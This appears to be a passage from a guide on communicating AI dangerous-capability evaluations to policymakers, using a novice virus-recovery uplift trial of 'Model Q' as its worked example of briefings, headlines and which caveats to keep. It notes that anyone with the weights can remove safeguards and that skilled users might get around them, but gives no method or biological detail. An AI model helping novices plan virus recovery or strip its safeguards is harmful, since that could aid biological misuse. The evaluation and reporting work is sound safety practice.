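> In October 2026, 180 novices each had eight hours to write a protocol for recovering a harmless virus. Virologists who didn't know which group each protocol came from judged 27 of 60 feasible in the group that had Model Q without safeguards and 12 of 60 in the group that had only the internet, a difference of 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 41). With safeguards on, the difference from the internet-only group was 3 points (−11 to 18). Participants had no training in getting around safeguards, and nobody tried the protocols in a laboratory.

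This version omits the average times because a real attacker would have far more than eight hours, so saving one hour hardly matters. The confidence intervals have to stay. Suppose the company had promised to treat an uplift of 30 points as crossing its threshold, as in STREAM's sample. The estimate of 25 is lower, but the interval extends to 41, so whether the model is below or above the threshold is undetermined, and the evidence would not support a company announcement that it is below.

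A three-sentence briefing for the official could read:

> Without its safeguards, Model Q helped novices plan how to recover a harmless virus. Experts judged 45% of their protocols feasible, compared with 20% of those written by novices who had only the internet, and the true gain is probably between 9 and 41 percentage points. With the safeguards on, the trial found no clear gain, but it could have missed a moderate one, and people skilled at getting around safeguards might do better. Nobody has tested whether novices could carry out the protocols. The evaluators should repeat the trial by June 2027, or sooner if better tools for running the model appear.

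The briefing leaves out the number of participants, because the range already reflects it. It replaces the second interval with "could have missed a moderate one", which is what the interval means for this decision. The eight-hour limit is the riskiest omission, since more time might have helped one group more than another. The official can still rely on the main comparison, because all the groups had the same limit.

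Then the minister asks, "Is it dangerous?" The official could answer:

> The model could be dangerous without its safeguards, because it then helps novices plan part of the work better than the internet does. But nobody has tested whether novices could carry out the work.

The answer leaves out all the numbers, the harmless virus, the result with safeguards on and the date. It is still correct because "better than the internet does" is true anywhere between 9 and 41 points. It also passes the four-part test for restatements, since the minister can tell what the evaluators tested, what they compared it with, under which conditions, and what remains unknown. It still mentions the untested laboratory work, even though the threat pathway is low in the order, because the minister asked about harm. Leaving out the date is fine in conversation, but a written answer should include it because people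 may quote it a year later.

The safeguards come first in the answer because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. The 45% therefore matters more to this decision than the 23%.

### Tempting versions to avoid

The same trial could produce all of these headlines:

| Headline | Effect | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "AI more than doubles amateurs' ability to make viruses" | Alarming | Participants wrote plans and made nothing, and the safeguards were off |
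| "Nearly half of novices can plan a virus with AI" | Alarming | It omits the 20% who succeeded without the model |
| "Model Q's makers can't rule out that it helps terrorists" | Alarming | It would be true of almost any model and omits the actual result |
| "Most novices fail at virus task even with AI" | Reassuring | It omits how many more failed without the model |
| "Model Q gives no significant help with safeguards on" | Reassuring | The trial could have missed a real benefit, and publishing the weights would let people remove the safeguards |
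| "No evidence that Model Q helps anyone make a virus" | Reassuring | Nobody looked for that evidence |

"Nearly half succeed" and "most fail" both describe a result in which 27 of 60 people succeeded. All three reassuring headlines are literally true, which makes them hard to correct. The last one can be rewritten as "nobody has tested whether Model Q helps people make a virus". The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* likewise encourages officials to report that a model has no published safety evaluations, but warns that the absence of a result "is not evidence of safety".

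### Whether officials will read the qualifications

An experienced adviser might object that officials skip qualified sentences, so anyone who wants to influence a decision should write "Model Q is dangerous" or "Model Q is safe" and put the rest in an annex. Wei's guess that a policymaker may have about a minute gives this objection some force, and a briefing with nine caveats may well get less attention than a blunt one that is wrong.

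But some qualifications change the decision, while others only protect the author. To tell them apart, a writer can delete a qualification and ask whether the official might now decide differently. This test extends the French advice that UK AISI summarised, to ask which results would change the next step. The words "without its safeguards" have to stay, because if they were deleted, the official might think that Model Q is already giving this help to the public and that publishing the weights would change little.

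"Further research is needed", "results may not generalise" and "AI evaluation is an emerging science" are true of every evaluation, so they can't help anyone choose between two courses of action. They mainly let the author say later that the warning was there. It is better to state a specific worry, such as that eight hours was too short.

Whether a qualification matters can depend on the decision. An official deciding whether to tighten checks on DNA orders needs to know that nobody tested the laboratory work, because those checks are meant to stop people who already have a plan. The date of the next trial matters less to her, since the checks would take time to set up.

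Some readers also need the uncertainty explained in plain language. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote its January 2026 draft guidance (described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*) mainly for technical staff. The Box Commons (2026), a small standards group, objected in a comment that the draft's advice on reporting "qualified claims" overlooks readers who may not understand confidence intervals, such as insurers, who already use evaluation data to set prices. The complaint is fair, and it is a reason to explain the uncertainty plainly, as the briefing on Model Q does, rather than to remove it.

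A qualifier is also harder to cut when it is part of the main sentence. An editor can easily delete a final paragraph headed "Limitations", but has to rewrite the main sentence to remove "compared with 20% from novices who had only the internet". A qualifier in the main sentence can still be lost in a summary. In the International AI Safety Report, the main sentence about the 77% of software flaws included the words "introduced by the competition organisers", but the executive summary left them out.
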